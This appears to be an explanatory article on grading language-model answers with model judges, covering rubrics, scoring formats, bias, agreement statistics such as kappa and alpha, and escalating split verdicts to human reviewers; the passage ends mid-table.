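# Grading helpfulness, style and coherence with model judges, and sending doubtful cases to human review

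## What a model judge is and why people still check it

A model judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder", is a large language model that grades text written by another language model. A developer gives it a request, one or more answers and a description of what counts as good, and it returns a score or a choice, often with a short explanation. Developers use model judges mostly to grade qualities that a computer cannot check against a list of right answers, such as helpfulness, style and coherence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists uses including comparing AI models, filtering machine-written training data and supplying reward signals for training.

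Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they keep waking at three in the morning and cannot get back to sleep, and asks what to do. Two systems answer, and both answers are factually correct. Answer A takes three paragraphs. It opens with sympathy and says that broken sleep is common, then recommends leaving the bed after about twenty minutes awake, reading something dull in dim light, going back when drowsy, and still getting up at the usual hour. Answer B gives the same advice in four short sentences. A tired person reading on a phone may well prefer B, while someone who has lain awake worrying for an hour may prefer A.

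An answer key works for a question about the capital of Australia, or for a program that either passes its tests or fails them. It does not work here, because anyone writing the ideal reply would first have to decide how much sympathy to include, and that decision would already settle the choice between A and B. Helpfulness, style and coherence are open-ended dimensions, meaning qualities that have no answer key and on which reasonable people may differ. *Best Practice* (2026) defines open-ended evaluations in much the same way, as tests with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

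Many tasks involve both kinds of quality. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Code can check the database to see whether the refund went through, but a person or a model has to read the conversation to judge whether the AI agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The guide recommends using code where possible, model judges for what code can't grade, and human graders sparingly, as an extra check.

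### Why counting words fails

For years researchers scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a reference, a sample answer written by a person. BLEU, designed for translation, counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the output occur in the reference. ROUGE, common in work on summaries, usually measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

A reference answer might be "If you are still awake after twenty minutes, leave the bed." The output "Can't drift off again? Get up for a while" gives nearly the same advice but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on either measure. The output "If you are still awake after twenty minutes, stay in the bed" gives the opposite advice but contains ten of the reference's eleven words. BLEU is also a poor measure of coherence. If the four sentences of Answer B were shuffled into a senseless order,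 the score would barely change, because BLEU normally counts sequences of at most four words.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and makes the same complaint. Scoring overlap with a single reference penalises valid paraphrases, which current models are very good at producing. Researchers still report BLEU and ROUGE partly because the older datasets have only one reference per item, which makes the calculation quick. Newer measures such as BERTScore handle paraphrases better because they compare meaning instead of exact wording. They still need a reference, though, and in the sleepless reader's case the dispute is entirely about which reference to choose.

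### Why people cannot grade everything

Human readers can weigh warmth against brevity, but they are slow and expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) asked three administrative assistants to grade school essays on a scale from one to six. Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. The model GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about 19 cents, at July 2025 prices. Workers from an online platform would have cost roughly $80 each, and experts would have cost more than the assistants. At the assistants' pace, one person would need more than a thousand hours to grade 10,000 answers, and the developer would need those hours again after the next change to the system.

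Model judging took shape in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called it "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The paper acknowledged other groups that were trying the same idea. G-Eval, a method in which the model works through a scoring form, dates from the same year.

Model judges have since become much more common. Among the papers Yang and colleagues reviewed, the share using a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to document such evaluations, notes that the practice has also spread to the social sciences.

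Figures from industry vary more. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, puts the use of model judges at 53.3% and human review at 59.8%. Applause, a software-testing company that surveyed more than a thousand developers and quality-assurance staff, reported in April 2026 that 33% of organisations used model judges and 61% relied on human evaluation. The surveys nearly agree on human review. They probably differ on model judges because LangChain sells tools for building and testing AI agents, so its respondents are likely to be keener than most on automated testing.

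### How a judge gives its verdict

A judge can grade in two basic formats. In direct scoring, it sees one answer and places it on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prints a short prompt for each format. With the direct-scoring prompt, the model rates a response from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returns a single whole number without explanation. With the pairwise prompt, it answers A, B or tie and gives a confidence rating.

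*Agent-as-a-Judge* writes the operation as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context that the developer supplies with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. $C$ deserves more attention than it tends to get. It usually includes a rubric: a set of criteria, each one a stated standard, with a description of what an answer must do to reach each level. A rubric for the sleep question might include the criterion "easy to act on in the middle of the night", and give the top level only to answers that a drowsy person could follow after one reading. With that line in $C$, a judge has a reason to pick B. If the developer replaces it with "acknowledges how the user feels", the same model reading the same two answers has a reason to pick A.

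Zheng and colleagues point out that in pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems being compared (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Direct scoring avoids this, but it may miss a slight difference between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift when the developer replaces the judge model.

### One case from start to finish

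Most of the work in using a model judge comes before the full run. In the usual workflow, as Chehbouni and colleagues describe it, the developer chooses the cases and the criteria, tries out models and prompts until one set-up seems satisfactory, and then runs the judge on every case. Afterwards, the developer typically measures how well the judge's scores correlate with another measure they trust.

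The developer in the sleep example might use two judges, built on models from different companies. Model judges that grade the same item form a panel, and two is the smallest panel possible. Both judges receive the request, the two answers and the rubric. Judge 1 returns A, with the explanation that A is more supportive and more thorough. Judge 2 returns B, with the explanation that B is direct and easier to follow.

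The developer has set a rule in advance that a case with a split verdict goes to a person before it enters the results. Moving a case up a level like this is called escalation. A case can also be escalated to a stronger model judge, which costs more per case.

The reviewer reads the request and both answers, preferably before seeing the judges' output, and chooses B because the user asked what to do and B tells them at once. A human decision that settles a disputed item is called an adjudication. Adjudication is older than model judges and also works when all the annotators are human. When Yang and colleagues labelled 110 papers by hand, two annotators read each paper and a third resolved any disagreement.

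The developer then records B as the final verdict, notes that a person decided it, and credits one win to the system that wrote B. The developer also keeps the two original verdicts and their explanations on file. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the judge as well as of the model under test. After a few hundred such cases, the developer can use these logs to count how often reviewers overruled Judge 1, and in what direction.

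If both judges had chosen A, that verdict would have gone into the results without human review. The process so far would not catch an error that both judges made, and judges on a panel do share errors. A careful developer therefore also has people review an audit sample, a random set of items that includes some on which the judges agreed. For example, if the judges agreed on 800 of 1,000 pairs of answers (invented figures), reviewers would read the 200 disagreements and perhaps 50 of the 800 agreements.

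The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and says automated evaluation is most useful alongside periodic human review. Anthropic advises calibrating a judge closely against human experts at the start, and considers occasional human review sufficient once the system has proved robust. Published research falls well short of both standards. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 46% of the 2025 papers used a model judge, but only 16% explicitly checked one against human evaluation.

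### Bias, uncertainty and human disagreement

A grade may look wrong or doubtful because of the judge's tendencies, because the case is hard for that judge, or because of the people whose opinion the judge is meant to predict. These causes need different remedies and are easy to confuse.

A judge is biased when a feature that should not count, or that human readers weigh differently, consistently pushes its verdicts in one direction. Judge 1 may have returned A only because A is longer. Asking it again would not reveal this, because a biased judge can return A every time. A better test is to pad Answer B with sentences that repeat its advice and run the comparison again. If the verdict flips to B, length was probably responsible, and the developer should repair or replace the judge so that reviewers don't have to keep correcting the same fault one case at a time.

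An uncertain judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Judge 2, for example, picks B in eleven of twenty runs and A in the other nine. This can happen even if no irrelevant feature is influencing its choice. The answers may be too close for this model to separate, or the rubric may leave unclear which quality matters more. A stronger judge or a more precise rubric can often help. Anthropic also suggests giving a judge a way out, such as returning "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

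People also disagree about some cases. If ten readers compare the two answers, six might choose B and four might choose A. Developers who want a single result to compare the judge with usually combine such ratings into a pooled human label, using the majority for choices and the mean or median for scores on a scale. The pooled label for this pair is B, so Judge 1, which returned A, is marked wrong even though four of the ten readers agree with it. A stronger judge cannot remove this split, because it comes from the readers.

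The developer can ask a narrower question, such as which answer would suit somebody who has to leave for work in three hours, or report the six-to-four split. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that people who run evaluations with model judges often don't specify whom the evaluation is for. They contrast summaries that inform healthcare decisions with summaries of book reviews on an online forum, where the stakes are far lower and the criteria should differ.

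Two judges can disagree for any of these reasons, and the reviewer can't tell which one applies from the disagreement alone. People also make plain mistakes when they grade, as Dev and colleagues warn when they caution against treating human labels as a gold standard. So the reviewer who chose B may have corrected a biased judge, resolved a close call, or only added one more vote on a question where the next reviewer would have chosen A.

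## How helpfulness, style and coherence become scores

Model judges and human reviewers both need a definition of each quality they grade. "Helpful", "well written" and "coherent" overlap in ordinary speech, and if a judge receives only the word, its scores will depend on how it interprets that word.

### Three dimensions and their neighbours

Helpfulness is how far an answer gets the user towards what they wanted, while correctness is whether its statements are true. "Many people wake at three in the morning" is correct but doesn't help someone who wants to get back to sleep. The two are related, since wrong advice rarely helps, and some judge prompts merge them. *PopAlign* (2024) includes a prompt that defines a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". A low score under that definition could mean that the answer was false or merely useless.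 *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) combines even more criteria into one score from 1 to 10, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

Style is how an answer addresses its reader, including its tone, formality and conciseness. Formatting is the answer's layout, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. If a developer puts a bullet in front of each of Answer B's four sentences, the formatting changes but the style stays the same. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 attributes on which two answers can differ, and separates formatting from a family of ten style attributes that includes formality and conciseness.

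Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and fluency is whether each one reads as natural, grammatical language. Shuffling Answer B's sentences would make it incoherent, but each sentence would still be fluent. Instructions with clumsy grammar and a clear order are coherent without being fluent.

Suppose a system misreads a question and explains, in well-ordered paragraphs, how to get a baby to sleep through the night. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a definition of coherence from older evaluations of summaries, in which a good summary should "build from sentence to sentence" into a body of information about a topic. By that standard, the baby answer deserves top marks for coherence despite very low marks for helpfulness.

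A judge may confuse coherence with relevance. In G-Eval, the model writes its own evaluation steps from the definition, and one of its steps for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which is a matter of relevance. A judge that applied the same step to the baby answer would mark it down for coherence too, and the developer would see two low scores for one fault. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found this kind of confusion in the models of the time. They sorted the often vague criteria of earlier studies into 11 aspects of quality, then altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect, to see how the scores changed.

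### From a criterion to a verdict

The developer first replaces a general term such as "helpfulness" with narrower criteria. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) uses five criteria for feedback on beginners' answers to programming questions. Good feedback acknowledges what the student got right, identifies at least one flaw if there is one, gives guidance the student can act on, avoids revealing too much of the answer, and uses a conversational tone. A judge would be least likely to infer the fourth criterion, because a message that gives away the solution can look like the most helpful of all.

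Next come the levels. A coherence scale for answers to the sleep question might look like this:

| Level | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Each sentence follows from the last, and the steps come in the order the reader will take them |
| 4 | One link is missing or one sentence is out of place, but the reader never has to go back |
| 3 | The main line is clear, but the reader has to reorder or connect some parts |
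| 2 | A few sentences connect, without a main line |
| 1 | The sentences could stand in any order |

The developer then puts the criterion and its levels into a prompt, together with the user's request, the answer and a form for the result. Many prompts also tell the judge to reason before it grades. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so only text before the score can influence it. The prompt in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* asks for the scores first, so the explanation that follows can only justify them. (This is less of a problem for models that reason privately before they reply.) In the *PopAlign* prompt, the judge first writes its own answer to the user's question and compares both candidates with it. This is a sensible way to catch arithmetic mistakes, but on the sleep question it may lead the judge to grade answers by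 how well they match its own taste.

The last step is the verdict, usually a number or a label that ordinary software can read off the form.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested how much a rubric contributes when model judges grade exam answers. With a rubric, small models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without one, scores rose and the judges agreed less. However, nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. A rubric for an open-ended dimension such as coherence has only its wording and no official answer, so it is likely to help less.

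### G-Eval's weighted score

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems when they asked a model for a score from 1 to 5. One digit, often 3, tended to dominate. The model also usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts of different quality tied. Their solution was to use the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

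Here $s_i$ is a level on the scale and $p(s_i)$ is the probability of that level. Suppose a judge grades Answer A for coherence and gives levels 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10 (invented figures). The score is

$$0.02(1) + 0.08(2) + 0.45(3) + 0.35(4) + 0.10(5) = 3.43$$

For Answer B the probabilities are 0.05, 0.25, 0.60, 0.08 and 0.02, which give 2.77. The most likely single digit is 3 for both answers, so ordinary scoring would probably report a tie. The weighted score separates them because the judge leaned towards 4 for A and towards 2 for B. It also discards information, since a judge that is certain of 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce 3.0. (Whether such probabilities are a trustworthy measure of confidence is a separate question.)

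GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running the model 20 times on each item, which amounts to averaging the 20 scores. They compared the results with human ratings of news summaries using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation across coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance was 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.165 for one version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure.

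The formula contributed very little of that improvement. Without the probabilities the correlation was 0.502, and without the model-written evaluation steps it was 0.500. Most of the improvement came from using GPT-4 as the judge. The steps also need proofreading, since one set printed in the paper describes a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest score.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

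Direct scoring assumes that a 4 from one judge means the same as a 4 from another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All 12 still correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. A judge that is equally harsh on every essay therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can push essays that deserve to pass below a fixed pass mark.

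Rankings suffer when judges favour different systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 350,000 judgements, using nine judges, a 0 to 5 scale and, for most of the question sets, 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts). If one judge scores an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the resulting scores can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

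where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems that the judges have in common and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. The number of questions does not appear in the formula, so adding questions cannot cure a judge's favouritism. Adding judges can. Among the six current judges, the ceiling on MT-Bench questions was 0.798, just short of the conventional target of 0.8, and on three other question sets it was between 0.829 and 0.929.

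Better instructions helped as well. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's template, reference answers and 1 to 10 scale on the same prompts, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed all three at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop.

Pairwise comparison did better still, with a ceiling of 0.986 for a single judge across 11 systems and both presentation orders. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That gap is larger than the median improvement in the published win rates that Anand collected, so a developer who uses pairwise comparison should run every pair in both orders.

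A pairwise verdict also cannot show that both answers are bad. If two replies about getting a baby to sleep are both unhelpful, the judge will still pick a winner. Direct scoring suits cases where an answer has to meet a fixed standard, while pairwise comparison suits cases where the developer only wants to know which of two systems is better. The *PopAlign* prompt uses the pairwise format but lets the judge say whether an answer is slightly or significantly better.

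### Breaking a vague quality into checks

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, replaces the broad scale with many specific criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations organised under seven themes and five evaluation axes. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used 500 of the conversations, which had between 2 and 32 criteria each and 11.5 on average.

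Such criteria are much more specific than "is this a helpful medical answer?" *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure stays high on a first drug. The criterion requires the answer to name a standard second-line type of drug and a correct starting dose. For the sleep question, a doctor might write "advises leaving the bed after a period awake" and "asks how long the problem has lasted". Two people who disagree about whether an answer is helpful can still agree on whether it asks that question.

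A met-or-unmet mark is precise, but it doesn't distinguish a clear explanation from a barely adequate one. The list also gives no credit for a strength that nobody thought to include, such as a well-chosen example that makes the advice easier to remember. An answer could meet every criterion on the sleep list and still be incoherent, unless the list included a criterion for coherence.

Experts also disagree about the checks themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8% of the variance in that disagreement to the particular case, so general differences between physicians or between criteria explain little of it. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that could have settled the matter, while genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. This suggests that fuller cases could help, as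 well as better criteria, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variance, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

A checkable criterion is useful only if the judge's verdict depends on whether the answer meets it. Bagaria and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on HealthBench criteria. For each of 493 criteria, another small model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of these pairs. When they instead kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. The model that wrote the altered texts may have caused some of the failures, and results for such a small judge are a poor guide to how the strongest current judges perform. Still, the test is inexpensive,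 and a developer can run it on any judge before relying on its verdicts.

### One criterion at a time, and the halo effect

With a dozen criteria, the developer can send the judge the whole list in one call or make a separate call for each. A single call is more efficient, but the criteria then affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared the two methods on up to ten HealthBench criteria per conversation. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of individual criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because, with ten criteria, a one-in-nine chance of a change on each will usually alter at least one verdict. Random variation was not the cause, since the models tested gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical call. Changing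 the order of the list could also change a verdict.

Criteria can affect each other through the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for the rest. For example, Answer A's sympathetic opening might raise its coherence score, even though the opening doesn't affect the order of the steps. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in human ratings in 1920. The effect is hard to measure because good qualities often do go together, and a careful writer may well be both clear and well organised. Researchers therefore look for more correlation between the scores than the quality of the work explains.

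Sunkavalli estimated this leftover correlation for the essay judges, whose rubric had five criteria. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

Model judges may show no more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but it compared judges of Portuguese essays with raters of English ones. A later check on the same English essays suggested that the judges' halo was weaker. Their median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the estimates change considerably with the method of calculation.

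Separate calls make verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made separate calls their main method because earlier researchers had recommended them to guard against halo effects. They note that the cost rises much more slowly than the number of calls. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with and without separate calls on nine human-labeled datasets. Their main conclusions, which compare these judges with a cheaper kind of classifier, held under both methods.

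### Seeing a quality and valuing it

A developer who grades each criterion separately still has to decide how to combine the scores. The developer can also ask the judge for an overall verdict, but that verdict may depend little on those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in judges' overall verdicts their own criterion scores could explain. The share ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

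Cao and colleagues studied this step in JudgeProfile, published in September 2026. They gave 21 model judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner for every pair and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as warmth, directness or factual accuracy. The researchers ran every attribute comparison with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They call the attribute verdicts "perception" and the weight each attribute carries in the overall choice "prioritization".

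In one case, a user asks how to tell a business partner that the user's company wants to write the first draft of a contract. One answer is a long, courteous email and the other is a short one. All seven human raters found the long email warmer and the short one more direct. Of the 21 model judges, 18 gave a definite and consistent answer on warmth and 17 did on directness, and all of those answers matched the human raters'. But the models preferred the long email by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the short one by 4 to 3. This is weak evidence that people and models have different preferences, because the human majority was a single vote and the dataset cuts off the end of the long email. The case does show that raters can agree on which answer is warmer and which is more direct but disagree on which is better.

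Across the collection, judges often agree on attributes while disagreeing on the winner. Cao and colleagues set aside two small judges that strongly favoured one position. Among the remaining judges, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. On 21 cases where the models had disagreed, human raters agreed 92.8% of the time on attributes and 57.6% of the time on the winner.

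Both attribute figures probably overstate how much the raters agree. The researchers picked the human cases by hand so that the differences would be easy to inspect. The 85.9% covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order changed. When the judges chose different winners, these were about 22% of the total. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, judges agree less about attributes than about winners. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners also agreed much less on some of the most important attributes, with 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy.

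To estimate what each judge values, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple model of its choices:

$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in the first answer, −1 if it found more in the second and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. Each $w$ is the attribute's weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The weights differed between judges but were stable within each one. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

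Cao and colleagues then kept the attribute verdicts unchanged and fitted new weights to each dataset's own labels, some from people and others from AI models or benchmarks. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a further test with four judges, they either listed the six most heavily weighted attributes in the prompt as a rubric or used a formula to combine each judge's separate verdicts on them. The formula did better for three judges and practically tied for the fourth. A rubric that lists "easy to act on" and "acknowledges how the user feels" still leaves their relative weight to the judge, so a developer who already knows which matters more may get better results by having the judge grade them separately and setting the weights in code.

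## Agreement with people who disagree among themselves

After Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, their judges agreed with those labels 72.0% of the time. Whether that is a good result depends on how often a judge would match the labels by chance and how often a single person would match them. Published comparisons often leave out one or both of these figures.

### Three measures of agreement

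Percentage agreement (also "raw agreement", "accuracy" or "exact match") is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It takes no account of luck. Suppose a judge and a person each decide whether 100 answers are coherent, with these invented results:

| | Person: coherent | Person: incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: coherent | 86 | 8 | 94 |
| Judge: incoherent | 4 | 2 | 6 |
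| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers. But both of them call nearly everything coherent, so they would have agreed on about 85 even if the judge had dealt out its 94 and 6 verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, which is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa is low because the judge caught only two of the ten incoherent answers. A judge that called every answer coherent would have higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of zero. If both raters had split their verdicts evenly between the two labels, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

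Rao and Callison-Burch tested a constant predictor, which ignores the reply, on HelpSteer2, a collection of AI assistants' replies that people have rated on ordered scales. It matched the human label 60.0% of the time. Three language models matched it less often: GPT-5.6 Luna 39.2% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 54.6%. One version of Decider, a cheaper model that returns probabilities and no text, beat the constant with 63.1%. But exact matching counts a score one level too low as a miss. On a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, the three language models and a fourth judge averaged 0.31, while a constant predictor gets zero.

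Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 1 and a 2 as closer than a 1 and a 5:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8.

Alpha is misleading when the scores hardly vary. Suppose a person gives 5 to nineteen of twenty answers and 4 to the last, and the judge does the same but gives its 4 to a different answer. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet alpha is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. $D_e$ is so small here that two mismatches push the observed disagreement just above it. Neither number is much use for assessing the judge, because twenty answers with only one low score from each rater are not enough to tell whether the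 judge recognises a weak answer.

### The argument for replacing human raters

The usual case for using a model judge in place of a person runs like this:

1. People who grade the same answers agree with each other at some rate.
2. The judge agrees with people at that rate or a higher one.
3. So the judge can stand in for a person.

The argument became standard with MT-Bench in 2023. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters agree on a randomly chosen question. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time.

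Those figures exclude ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on first questions when it compared answers in pairs, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On follow-up questions, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. When GPT-4 instead scored each answer separately and the researchers turned the scores into choices, its agreement with people fell to 60% on first questions and 59% on follow-ups, again with ties included.

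Human agreement rates also mean little by themselves. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports raw agreement of 0.827 between people on MT-Bench, but an alpha of only 0.478, so a judge that matches human agreement there has met a low standard. Individual votes were not very firm either. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The judgement may have pointed out something they had missed, or just been persuasive.

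*Rating Roulette* reports lower raw agreement for GPT-4 (0.671, with an alpha of 0.396) than for people (0.827) on MT-Bench. The apparent contradiction with the 2023 result may arise because the human figure excludes ties and GPT-4's includes them. The human figure is close to what Zheng and colleagues found without ties, and GPT-4's is close to what they found with ties.

Ties probably complicate a larger study as well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its raw agreement was 84.9%. Every judge's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by at least 33 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. If answers A and B win equally often and there are no ties, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Their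 raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them, which would explain much of the remaining difference. A kappa of 0.511 also looks less poor next to the agreement between people, which had an alpha of 0.478.

A judge's agreement rate also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the 2023 data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. A developer comparing two versions of the same product will mostly have close pairs, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

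Even a judge that truly matches the human rate may not be reading the answers well. Rao and Callison-Burch also used LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Individual raters there matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4% of the time, while the three language models matched the human labels 65.0% to 71.6% of the time. By the replacement argument, the models are better than people. But a baseline that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge differed from it significantly. (The comparison with people is slightly unequal, since each rater faced an average of one rating fewer.)

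Even if a model judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, it may not be able to replace them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that statistics such as alpha assume that raters are interchangeable and that their mistakes are mostly random. Machine errors tend to be systematic. If ten people each misjudge one answer in five for different reasons, many of the mistakes cancel out when a developer combines their ratings. A single model that misjudges one in five because it underrates short answers could agree with people just as often, but it will repeat that mistake across all 10,000 items, and the bias will remain in the average.

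### Measuring a person in the same way as the judge

Many studies also compare the judge with the pooled human label but compare individual people's ratings with each other. The pooled label is easier to match because individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out. To test a person on the judge's task, researchers have to set one rater aside and compare that rater with the pooled label of the rest.

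He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three collections of texts from software engineering:

- 1,163 short summaries of Java and Python code, each with three ratings from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated each from 0 to 4 on how well it stated what had changed and why.
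- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated from 1 to 5 for readability.

He and colleagues took the best model judge that each earlier study had reported: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They compared every judge with the median human score. For the human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the prompts from the original studies. The table shows the resulting alphas over all items.

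| Quality | One person with the others | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summary, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Adequacy of summary, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
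| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
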